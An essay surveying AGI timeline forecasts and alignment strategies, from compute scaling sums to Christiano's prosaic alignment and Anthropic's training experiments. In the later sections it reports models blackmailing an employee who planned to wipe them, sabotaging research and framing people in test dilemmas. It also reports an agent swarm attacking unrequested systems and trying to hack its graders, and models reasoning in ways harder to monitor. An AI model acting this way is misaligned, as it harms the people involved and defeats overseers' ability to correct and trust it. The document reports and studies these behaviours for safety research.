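The compute behind leading models had roughly tripled each year for a decade and a half, and efficiency had grown about as fast. In image recognition, where researchers published their methods, the compute needed for a given accuracy fell by about two-thirds each year. Estimates for language models are similar but less certain, and the leading laboratories no longer publish the figures needed to check them. Aschenbrenner relied partly on prices instead. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at release as GPT-3 had,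 though it was far better. Prices are a loose guide, since a company can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

Aschenbrenner also expected gains from "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it work in steps or search the web. In METR's tests of agents built on the same base version of GPT-4, such changes raised the success rate from 5 percent for the raw model to 20 percent after OpenAI's further training, and to nearly 40 percent with later training and better tools. But he found these gains hard to express in orders of magnitude, so he left them out of the sum and treated them as additional.

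"Situational Awareness" measures progress against the step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much physical compute, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, and better methods added another 1 to 2, for a total of about 4.5 to 6. The paper compares that step to going from a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's, and suggests that another step of the same size could well take models to AGI.

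With half an order of magnitude a year from each source, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the next step would take 4.5 to 6 years, ending between September 2027 and March 2029, so the trend alone only just reaches 2027. Aschenbrenner's best guess was faster growth, about five orders of magnitude in four years, which would end the step between late 2026 and the beginning of 2028. He also thought it plausible that companies would build training clusters costing $100 billion or more by the end of 2027.

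If compute growth halves, the yearly total falls to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the step takes 6 to 8 years and ends between March 2029 and March 2031. The delay is only 18 months to two years, because efficiency keeps growing at the same rate. But the two rates are probably linked, since researchers need compute to test new methods. If both halve, the step takes 9 to 12 years and ends between 2032 and 2035.

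Some slowdown may already have happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, which was then a year old. They stressed that they were very unsure, because companies hide these figures.

On Aschenbrenner's own account, a long slowdown could push AGI much later. He expected about ten orders of magnitude of growth over the 2020s, partly from gains that nobody can repeat. A company can raise its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 billion, but the world economy isn't big enough for it to repeat that increase. Chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once. He concluded that AGI will probably come either within this period of fast growth or much later. If he is right, forecasters should spread their uncertainty over the number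 of orders of magnitude AGI needs, not evenly over calendar years.

### From compute to ability

The weakest step in the calculation is from effective compute to a level of ability. Aschenbrenner had measurements, or at least estimates, of the compute, but he relied on an analogy with schoolchildren for the abilities, and he called that analogy flawed.

A person takes about 12 years to go from preschooler to high-schooler, and the models took about 4. Aschenbrenner extended this threefold pace for four more years, which would produce the equivalent of someone in their late twenties with a PhD. Two years earlier, the computer scientist Boaz Barak had used the same kind of comparison in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* but arrived at a much slower pace. He observed that scores tend to rise with the logarithm of a model's size, and suggested that a laboratory that had built a virtual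 sixth-grader should expect a virtual seventh-grader a year later. On that assumption, the high-schooler of 2023 is an undergraduate in 2027. Both men assumed steady progress on a logarithmic scale, but they disagreed about how much ability each order of magnitude adds, which can't be determined from the growth rates alone.

It's also unclear that the step from high-schooler to researcher is like the step from preschooler to high-schooler. A high-schooler is better than a preschooler at nearly everything an exam can test. A good researcher differs from a high-schooler partly in knowledge, which models acquire easily, and partly in judgement and the ability to pursue a project for months, which exams don't measure. Barak considered a high exam score no more meaningful than a win at chess. Early AI researchers had assumed that a program that could beat the world chess champion would have to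 be generally intelligent. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, reportedly expected a machine with average human intelligence by the end of that decade.

Aschenbrenner answered that GPT-4 mostly had the necessary intelligence but was held back by obvious handicaps. He compared it to a new employee who had arrived five minutes earlier and read none of the company's documents. GPT-4 could also sustain only a few hundred tokens of coherent thought, equivalent to a few minutes of a person's work, while several months' work would take millions. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan and correct its errors over such lengths, and that this could help as much as the increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

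That guess was very good, since OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model three months later. Much of the progress since then has therefore come from the source that Aschenbrenner left out of his sum. If AGI arrives in 2027, he will have been right about the date, but his sum will only partly explain why.

Forecasters with more elaborate models have the same difficulty. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland and Kokotajlo work, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They first tied its arrival to METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. *Q1 2026 Timelines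 Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his own requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his estimate that task length doubles every four months, that judgement alone makes the predicted date about six months earlier.

They now prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one is doubling and extend that trend. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the next three doublings would bring them to 2, 3 and 5 times their speed without it. This is an improvement because it directly measures how useful AI is for the relevant work, but somebody still has to decide how much uplift counts as automation.

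### How much scale, and at what price

Barak assumed for the sake of argument that scale was enough and asked what it would cost. He thought that a system able to replace people in many remote jobs would need at least 10 to 100 trillion parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model 100 times larger costs 10,000 times as much to train. Scaling up from GPT-3's cost of about $5 million gives $50 billion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for one with 100 trillion. He doubted that anyone would build a system costing more than $100 billion.

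Running the model would also be expensive. To simulate a worker, it would have to generate the thoughts behind each sentence as well as the sentence itself, and perhaps produce 10 to 100 attempts to get one reliable answer. Barak estimated that this would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour for the smaller model and ten times that for the larger one.

The compute behind these prices is in line with Aschenbrenner's projections, even though the prices make the project sound hopeless. Barak's smaller model would use about 10,000 times GPT-3's training compute, which is roughly 2 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4 used, and his larger one would need 4 to 4.5 orders of magnitude more. Aschenbrenner expected to pass both by the end of 2027. Barak's prices are so high mainly because he held hardware and methods fixed at their 2022 level, whereas Aschenbrenner assumed that methods would improve about threefold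 every year. Barak noted that better hardware would lower the costs, and he listed more efficient training among the problems to solve. He also thought that scale alone would not be enough.

Patel (2023) gave a much higher estimate of the compute needed in *Will scaling work?*, an essay written as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic argues that training an AI to write a scientific paper, and so help automate research, would take 10³⁵ FLOP. That is nine orders of magnitude more than the largest models of the time, and it would require 100,000 times as much text as seemed to exist. The believer replies that a model 10,000 times larger than GPT-4 would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP, and that Britain spent 7 percent of its GDP on railways in 1847.

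The table compares the three estimates, counting from GPT-4's release.

| Estimate | Orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 | Date if effective compute grows by 1 a year | Date if it grows by 0.75 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak: 10 to 100 trillion parameters | about 2 to 4.5 | 2025 to 2027 | 2025 to 2029 |
| Aschenbrenner: another step like GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 4.5 to 6 | 2027 to 2029 | 2029 to 2031 |
| Patel's sceptic: 10³⁵ FLOP | about 9 | 2032 | 2035 |

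The amount of compute needed affects the date more than the growth rate does, and it is the less certain of the two. The sceptic's figure of 10³⁵ FLOP is probably too high. It is an estimate of the compute a model would need to write a whole paper that nobody could tell from a person's, but a model could be useful in research long before it could do that. The models that have since proved major theorems used far less compute. The sceptic also says that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning increases a model's underlying abilities. That objection was fair in 2023 but is much harder to defend now that there are reasoning models.

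Patel gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that the sceptic was right about language models and all similar systems.

### Doubt and urgency

Patel's split between two possibilities is a sensible way to treat the whole question. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone sees a 30 percent chance that scale suffices. If it does, they think AGI is 80 percent likely within five years, and if it doesn't, 10 percent likely. Their overall chance of AGI within five years is

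0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31

This person thinks scale probably won't be enough, but should still plan for a nearly one in three chance of AGI within five years. If they become much more sceptical and lower the 30 percent to 10, the total is still 17 percent. That is a serious risk if the safety work will take more than five years, so doubting the claim about scale doesn't remove the urgency.

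The 80 percent deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because scale could suffice but require more compute than will be available within five years. Replacing the 80 percent with 10 gives a total of at most 10 percent, however likely it is that scale suffices. A sceptic arguing for a late date therefore does better to focus on how much compute is needed than on whether scale could work in principle.

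### If the field needs a new paradigm

The example also assumes a 10 percent chance of AGI within five years if scale is not enough. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that people who want a new paradigm tend to set such estimates too low. His rule of thumb gives about a 25 percent chance of an advance as large as the transformer or deep learning within three to five years. If AGI immediately followed such an advance, the total chance in the example would rise to about 41 percent.

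Alexander also argues that laboratories have little incentive to pursue a replacement for language models while the models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stopped, he expects "a few months of confusion" in which laboratories would try existing proposals, after which progress would resume.

Something like this happened in 2024, when pretraining gave disappointing results and reasoning models took over within months. But OpenAI had seen convincing results from reasoning models since mid-2023, so the replacement was well advanced by the time the companies needed it. If the missing piece is continual learning and no lab has a method nearly ready, the confusion could last much longer.

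In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, an earlier reply to Alexander, Marcus thought that such a shift was probably necessary. Patel's sceptic is more pessimistic about how soon it could come, arguing that a new architecture would have to improve on the transformer by more than the transformer improved on the LSTM, and that the earlier advance took over 20 years. But if advances of that size arrive at random, once every 20 years on average, the chance of one within five years is still 1 − e^(−5/20), or 22 percent.

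A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* makes the better objection that people expect AGI soon only because language models have been so successful. On this view, anyone who decides that language models won't lead to AGI also gives up the main evidence that it is near. The objection has force, though a new approach could at least start with existing data centres.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year away, but many shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of them in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they had promised within six months generally took between six and 18 months. The table compares some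 of these forecasts with results from a survey about 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's own) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Length of software task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 | Todd |
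| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 | Todd |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% | Epoch AI |
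| SWE-Bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (survey median) | 81% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |

"Almost everyone" is a little too strong, because the survey's respondents were nearly exact on FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified. Most of their large misses were about 2026, when progress was faster. Cotra (2026) describes another miss in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March METR's estimate of that task length was already about 12 hours, up from 5, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

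Nearly all these questions are about revenue or tests with checkable answers. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. So the record is a good reason to expect faster progress on benchmarks than forecasters predict, but a weaker reason to expect an AI that can do most people's jobs to arrive sooner.

The most detailed forecast that can now be checked against events is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at the leading company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Todd says the figure had reached 70 to 90 percent by August. Revenue is ahead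 of the scenario, in which the leading company earns at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate that month was about $65 billion.

At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, so they moved those events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That estimate did not account for AI speeding up its own development, and their forecasts have since changed mainly because of this effect.

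### AI's contribution to AI research

Aschenbrenner expected something far more capable to follow AGI quickly. He argued that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The current dispute is whether this kind of feedback, called recursive self-improvement, has already begun, before AGI.

Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, because it wrote much of the company's code. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which supports his claim. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That implies that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

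A factor of 1.7 is far short of ten, but it still matters to Aschenbrenner's sum. If it applied only to efficiency, it would raise efficiency growth from 0.5 to 0.85 orders of magnitude a year. Even if compute growth halved, the total would be 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, slightly more than in the original sum.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, has argued since the 2010s that such feedback need not keep accelerating, because each gain in intelligence may be harder to achieve than the last. Suppose that designing a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then, in the same time, design one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, and so less intelligent than itself. His argument counts against an intelligence explosion more than against a speed-up. Research can go 1.7 times as fast for a while even if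 every further gain is harder, and we can't tell from METR's estimate whether that factor will keep rising.

In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of Lifland and his colleagues, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company that had this technology would rather keep its AI researchers and no people than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, the whole group forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

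This is a big change in three months, and it depends heavily on METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration from 1.3-fold to threefold, and its 80 percent figure is a guess. At the low end, AI would contribute a factor of about 1.2, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker. Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved in both directions. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April.

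### Dates at the end of 2026

Much later dates still have support. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, cites a panel of experts and superforecasters whose median date for AGI was 2050. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel also answered in April and May, before the year's most striking results, and Todd's scoring suggests that such panels have predicted slower progress than occurred. Lee contrasts the panel's forecast with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's yearly survey whose last prediction for the next 12 months is "AGI 2027". The prediction doesn't include a definition of AGI, so Lee doubts that anyone will be able to tell in a year whether it came true.

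The founders of DeepMind are closer to Aschenbrenner. According to Digg, Shane Legg said in November that the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 was over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Hassabis also sees about an even chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. He can hold both views only if he expects any missing ideas to be found quickly.

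## Christiano's plan for aligning AGI built from known methods

If AGI is as near as Legg and Hassabis expect, alignment researchers have only a few years left. But if it will come from known methods, they can study those methods now, as Paul Christiano argued in his November 2016 essay "Prosaic AI alignment". He defined prosaic AGI as a system that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. The broad version of the claim about scale is that AGI can be built this way.

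Christiano put the chance of such a system above 10 percent, though he did not predict that one was coming. He based this partly on the fact that learning algorithms with a lot of compute had done surprisingly well for 30 years against methods that required understanding how to think. He argued that this probability was high enough to make prosaic AGI the largest focus of alignment research.

### Why start before AGI exists

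Christiano expected developers to train prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning. He worried about what they would be able to reward, because they knew how to train a system to maximise a number such as profit but not how to train one to do what its owners actually wanted. He imagined software running a company on its own, with profit as the reward. While such companies are weak, their owners and the law can control them, and customers get cheaper goods. More capable software might also make money by influencing governments or extorting people, and eventually neither the owners nor the police could restrain it.

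They could deploy only systems restricted enough to control. But anyone who ignored the restrictions would gain an advantage, and a few defectors might overtake the careful majority. Christiano thought people would probably cope with this, but he found the risk of disaster unacceptable.

Some researchers preferred to wait until they knew what AGI looked like before working on alignment. Christiano replied that building a prosaic AGI would show which design works and provide experimental data. But by definition it would involve no deep new idea about intelligence, so he saw little reason to expect that building it would produce one about alignment. In 2016 researchers could already write a program that might become superhuman with enough compute and adjustment, but for alignment they had only research projects of unpredictable length.

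He also put a limit on how much researchers lose by starting before they know the details. Suppose each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and the most likely design has probability *p*. An hour of work on that design now has a chance *p* of being useful, while an hour of work after the design is known will certainly address the right one. Waiting therefore makes an hour at most 1/*p* times as productive. If *p* is 0.25, an hour now achieves, on average, at least as much as 15 minutes later, which is a modest loss if researchers may not have time to do the work later. A researcher who works on the wrong design could achieve far less.

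A 10 percent chance can justify a large share of the effort because of timing. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if AGI arrives within 15 years, since the early work on a problem tends to achieve the most. Known methods are also the likeliest route to an early AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within 15 years if known methods suffice and a 10 percent chance if they don't. Counting early arrival as ten times as important as late, the two cases have these weights:

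- known methods suffice: 0.1 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.55
- they don't: 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.71

Work on aligning AGI built from known methods then deserves about 24 percent of the effort, even though the chance that AGI is built that way is 10 percent. If that chance rises to 50 percent, the share rises to 74 percent.

Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believed that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every possible approach. If MIRI was right, developers would be unable to catch up on alignment later and would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe, so he wanted strong evidence early.

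His own candidate solution became known as iterated amplification. A person answers hard questions with help from several copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole team, and repeat the process with the new one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected that such an intricate scheme was unlikely to work on the first try.

Ten years later, known methods look much more promising than Christiano's 10 percent suggested. He was less accurate about how they would be trained. He thought that anything other than reinforcement learning would need new ideas to exceed human ability, but today's developers begin with pretraining on human text. Pretraining changed the alignment problem more than he had allowed for, because developers can now describe good behaviour in plain English and train a model on the description. His limit of 1/*p* also depends on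 researchers being able to name the most likely design. Few people in 2016 would have named a text predictor, so *p* was small for the design that developers ended up using, and starting early was less efficient than he suggested.

### A brain-like design

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes thinks the field is preparing for the wrong kind of AI. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. When asked directly, many of them agree that the methods might change, but they answer every other question as though the methods won't.

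Byrnes expects AGI to come from an algorithm like the one in the human cortex. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks it runs essentially a single learning algorithm. Nobody knows how that algorithm works, but its design fits in our genome, and without modification it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. So there is at least one learning algorithm that reaches general intelligence and that nobody has yet discovered. Byrnes guesses that a developer could train such a system from scratch on something like one gaming graphics chip, with a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. Tens of thousands of people or groups might then be able to build one.

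Christiano thought work on prosaic systems would help even if AGI turned out to be different, because AGI would probably share many of their techniques. Much of that advantage disappears if Byrnes is right. He expects the new kind of AI to be far more prone to scheming and deception than language models, so methods that work on language models may carry over poorly.

His estimate of at most 30 person-years of further research also means that ten people could take the new design to superintelligence within three years. The AI 2027 scenario assumes millions of person-years for the same step. On his estimate, researchers would have almost no time to find and correct failures in intermediate systems.

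The cortex is good evidence that another powerful algorithm exists, but weak evidence that a small team will find one soon, and it doesn't show that language models can't reach AGI by another route. Byrnes believes they never will, but he doesn't argue for this in the post and allows that he could be wrong. His timeline for AGI, "probably 5–25 years", is also a loose guess.

Events have also weakened one of Byrnes's analogies. To explain how everyone could miss a simple idea for decades, he pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. A mathematician has since proved it with a language model's help. That makes it harder to believe, as Byrnes did, that language models will help find the new design only as other research tools do. If they do much of the discovering, their alignment matters even if they never become AGI, because people will rely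 on them to build later systems.

Byrnes is already studying the brain circuits behind innate human drives. He hopes to learn how to give a brain-like AI good motives before anyone can build one. In effect, he is applying Christiano's advice to a different AI design.

### Whether current models say anything about AGI

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a post from late 2023, reaches a similar conclusion without predicting what the new design will be. Its author worries about systems that model the world, pursue goals and hide their plans as people do, but have inhuman values and far more processing power. The language models of the time showed little sign of this. Optimists took that as good news about AGI, while the author took it as a sign that language models would not become AGI. On this view, whatever limited the models also made them safe, so removing the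 limit, possibly through a change that looked minor, would also remove the safety.

One critic replied that an AI no smarter than people could still transform research. If it were well aligned, cheap and 100 times as fast as a person, it could far exceed all existing alignment work within a year. The critic also saw about a 15 percent chance that models would automate research while still needing to write down any complicated plan, which would let people catch a deception by reading it. Researchers can learn from more than ordinary chatbots by deliberately training a model to have a dangerous fault and then studying it. The author admitted that the title might not be accurate but mostly stood by it.

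The post predicted that language models could grow a thousandfold without becoming dangerous agents or making great discoveries, as long as developers kept the same training setup. But developers changed the setup, using reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which have since helped prove famous theorems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack into the software that graded them. The post's warning that capability and danger would arrive together looks right in hindsight. But their arrival also means that current models now provide relevant data, since researchers can study the dangerous behaviour in existing systems.

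### Training that carries over

Anthropic has the kind of data Christiano hoped for. It tests models with fictional dilemmas in which they can do something unethical to achieve a goal. In one, the model reads a company's email and learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed the employee.

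In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this and also improve behaviour elsewhere. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the test and so could not have included descriptions of it. The table shows how often versions of Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

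| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

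The first two rows show that the model improved only a little, which is surprising because the training examples closely resembled the test and the AI behaved well in all of them. Examples that also explained the AI's choice worked much better.

The last row matters more for AGI. In the advice examples, a person asks what to do and the model only talks, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Yet the model learned from them to behave well when it faced the dilemma itself, with a twenty-eighth as much text. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, so almost all the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

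Kutasov and colleagues then ran a broader automated audit, and the model trained on advice again did better than those trained on dilemmas like the test's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on a safety test can therefore stop the test from detecting a fault that the model still has.

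Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved because their earlier safety training had consisted too much of ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar situation they fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs, much of it from science fiction. Two results fit this explanation. In one version of the test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning.

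Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can learn different values if they were first trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. Examples of good behaviour are compatible with many underlying values, and the earlier documents help determine which ones the model learns.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, when Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants and found a few methods that carried over, though the most obvious one did not. Lindsey was also writing seven months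 later, about training in general.

Christiano was right that researchers could find a failure in an existing system, test explanations for it and reduce it. But they can't yet predict how far an improvement will carry over, and AGI will face situations that nobody has thought to test.

### From small models to large ones

For Christiano's plan to work, lessons from today's systems must also hold for much more capable ones. Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to every Claude model Anthropic released from Opus 4.5 on and saw improvements, but they have no systematic evidence on how the effect changes with scale. They don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

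In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether training methods developed on one model also work on larger ones. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

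That factor of 4.7 is only about two-thirds of an order of magnitude. Most of GPT-3's skill at arithmetic appeared within the last 13-fold increase in size. A safety method could similarly work across a factor of 4.7 and then fail once a larger model gained a relevant ability. For example, if a small model is too weak to maintain a deception, its honesty after training is poor evidence that a model able to maintain one would also be honest.

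At least one safety method is already becoming less effective as models improve. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Developers therefore have less reason to hope that models would have to plan any deception in readable text. Lindsey's team now works on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity instead.

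Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, draws the same distinction between present and future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and thought he would probably trust the considered values of one, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a median human. But he remained very worried about later models. Someone who expects small systems to fail just as large ones do could not easily hold both views.

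### When extra time is useful

The basic reason to want a slowdown, according to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that in some realistic scenarios AI will kill or disempower everyone unless alignment researchers get much more time. But an extra year is more useful at some stages than at others.

Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because that year's models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong.

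This conflicts with Christiano's claim in 2016 that alignment was already nearly as tractable as it would be with AGI available. The blackmail experiments support Amodei's view, because they needed a model that could read email, use tools, notice that it had leverage over someone and give reasons for its choice. Anthropic discovered the problem in the Claude 4 models and had eliminated it on that test by Opus 4.5, about six months later. An extra year in 2023 would not have helped much, because models at the time could barely produce this failure.

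It could still have helped with theory. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the question of whether alignment requires 10 to 30 years of research that must be done in sequence. For that kind of work, a year in 2023 was as useful as a year now. Christiano's search for an approach that would work at all was partly this kind of work.

A better argument for slowing down late is that a slowdown now extends the period between the first informative models and the first dangerous ones. A one-year pause in 2023 would have postponed both, leaving that period the same length, or shorter if chips had piled up during the pause. But the same reasoning can always justify putting off the slowdown another year, since next year's models will be more informative still. The argument only works if developers slow down while failures are still survivable, and Amodei thinks that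 leaves them little time. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

### How much time is enough

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His estimate depends on how much researchers can learn from current models and on developers using the time for alignment.

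The AI Futures Project thinks the work needs far longer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not believe the field is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The group has modelled how long various measures would postpone dangerous AI, but its estimate of how long the work needs is a judgement about how far researchers are from a solution. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo likewise makes gaining time the first principle of his plan for a slowdown, with AI research advancing every year at an ordinary pace.

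Part of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and each extra year of research halves it. Two years would cut the risk greatly, to 5 percent, but getting it below 1 percent would take more than four. If each halving takes two years, the risk is still 10 percent after two years, and getting below 1 percent takes almost nine. These numbers are invented, but they show that Amodei and Lifland could agree about the speed of research and still want very different delays.

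AI may shorten the work. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods against the same failures, and the best methods that AI agents developed beat theirs. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve the results. But the comparison covered only failures that a benchmark can measure, and people would have to judge much of the work on superintelligence without one.

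Byrnes would also like AGI to come later, but he doubts that slowing the large laboratories would delay it. He thinks brain-like AI will come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish openly, and that a limit on large training runs would not affect them. He worries that campaigns against language models might help these researchers, who can tell the campaigners that they don't like language models either.

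## "AGI in sight": the argument that the field is racing toward danger

How much time alignment researchers get depends partly on how hard the laboratories compete. In *AGI in sight*, published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, staff at the AI laboratory Conjecture argued that this competition was heading for disaster. They could think of no remaining obstacle to AGI that would take developers more than six months of work to overcome. They saw no way to make AGI safe, and they thought the race to build it had already begun.

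"AGI in sight" told readers to treat it as biased, because other companies could see Conjecture as a competitor. Conjecture was working on AI systems with firm limits on what they can do, so it stood to gain if people came to fear the usual kind. The essay also said that things were worse than it described, since its writers could not repeat what people had told them privately. Outsiders can't check that claim, so it adds little to the public argument.

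### How the forecast has held up

"AGI in sight" listed Gato, game-playing agents, image generators and robots as evidence that obstacles were falling quickly. It also claimed that AI was superhuman at just about any task for which people could define a benchmark. That was wrong, because until late 2024 language models could solve hardly any of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which people found easy.

The essay invited anyone who knew of a major obstacle to say so without naming it, presumably to avoid giving developers ideas. The precaution is understandable, but it kept readers from examining the supposed obstacles and judging whether six months would be enough.

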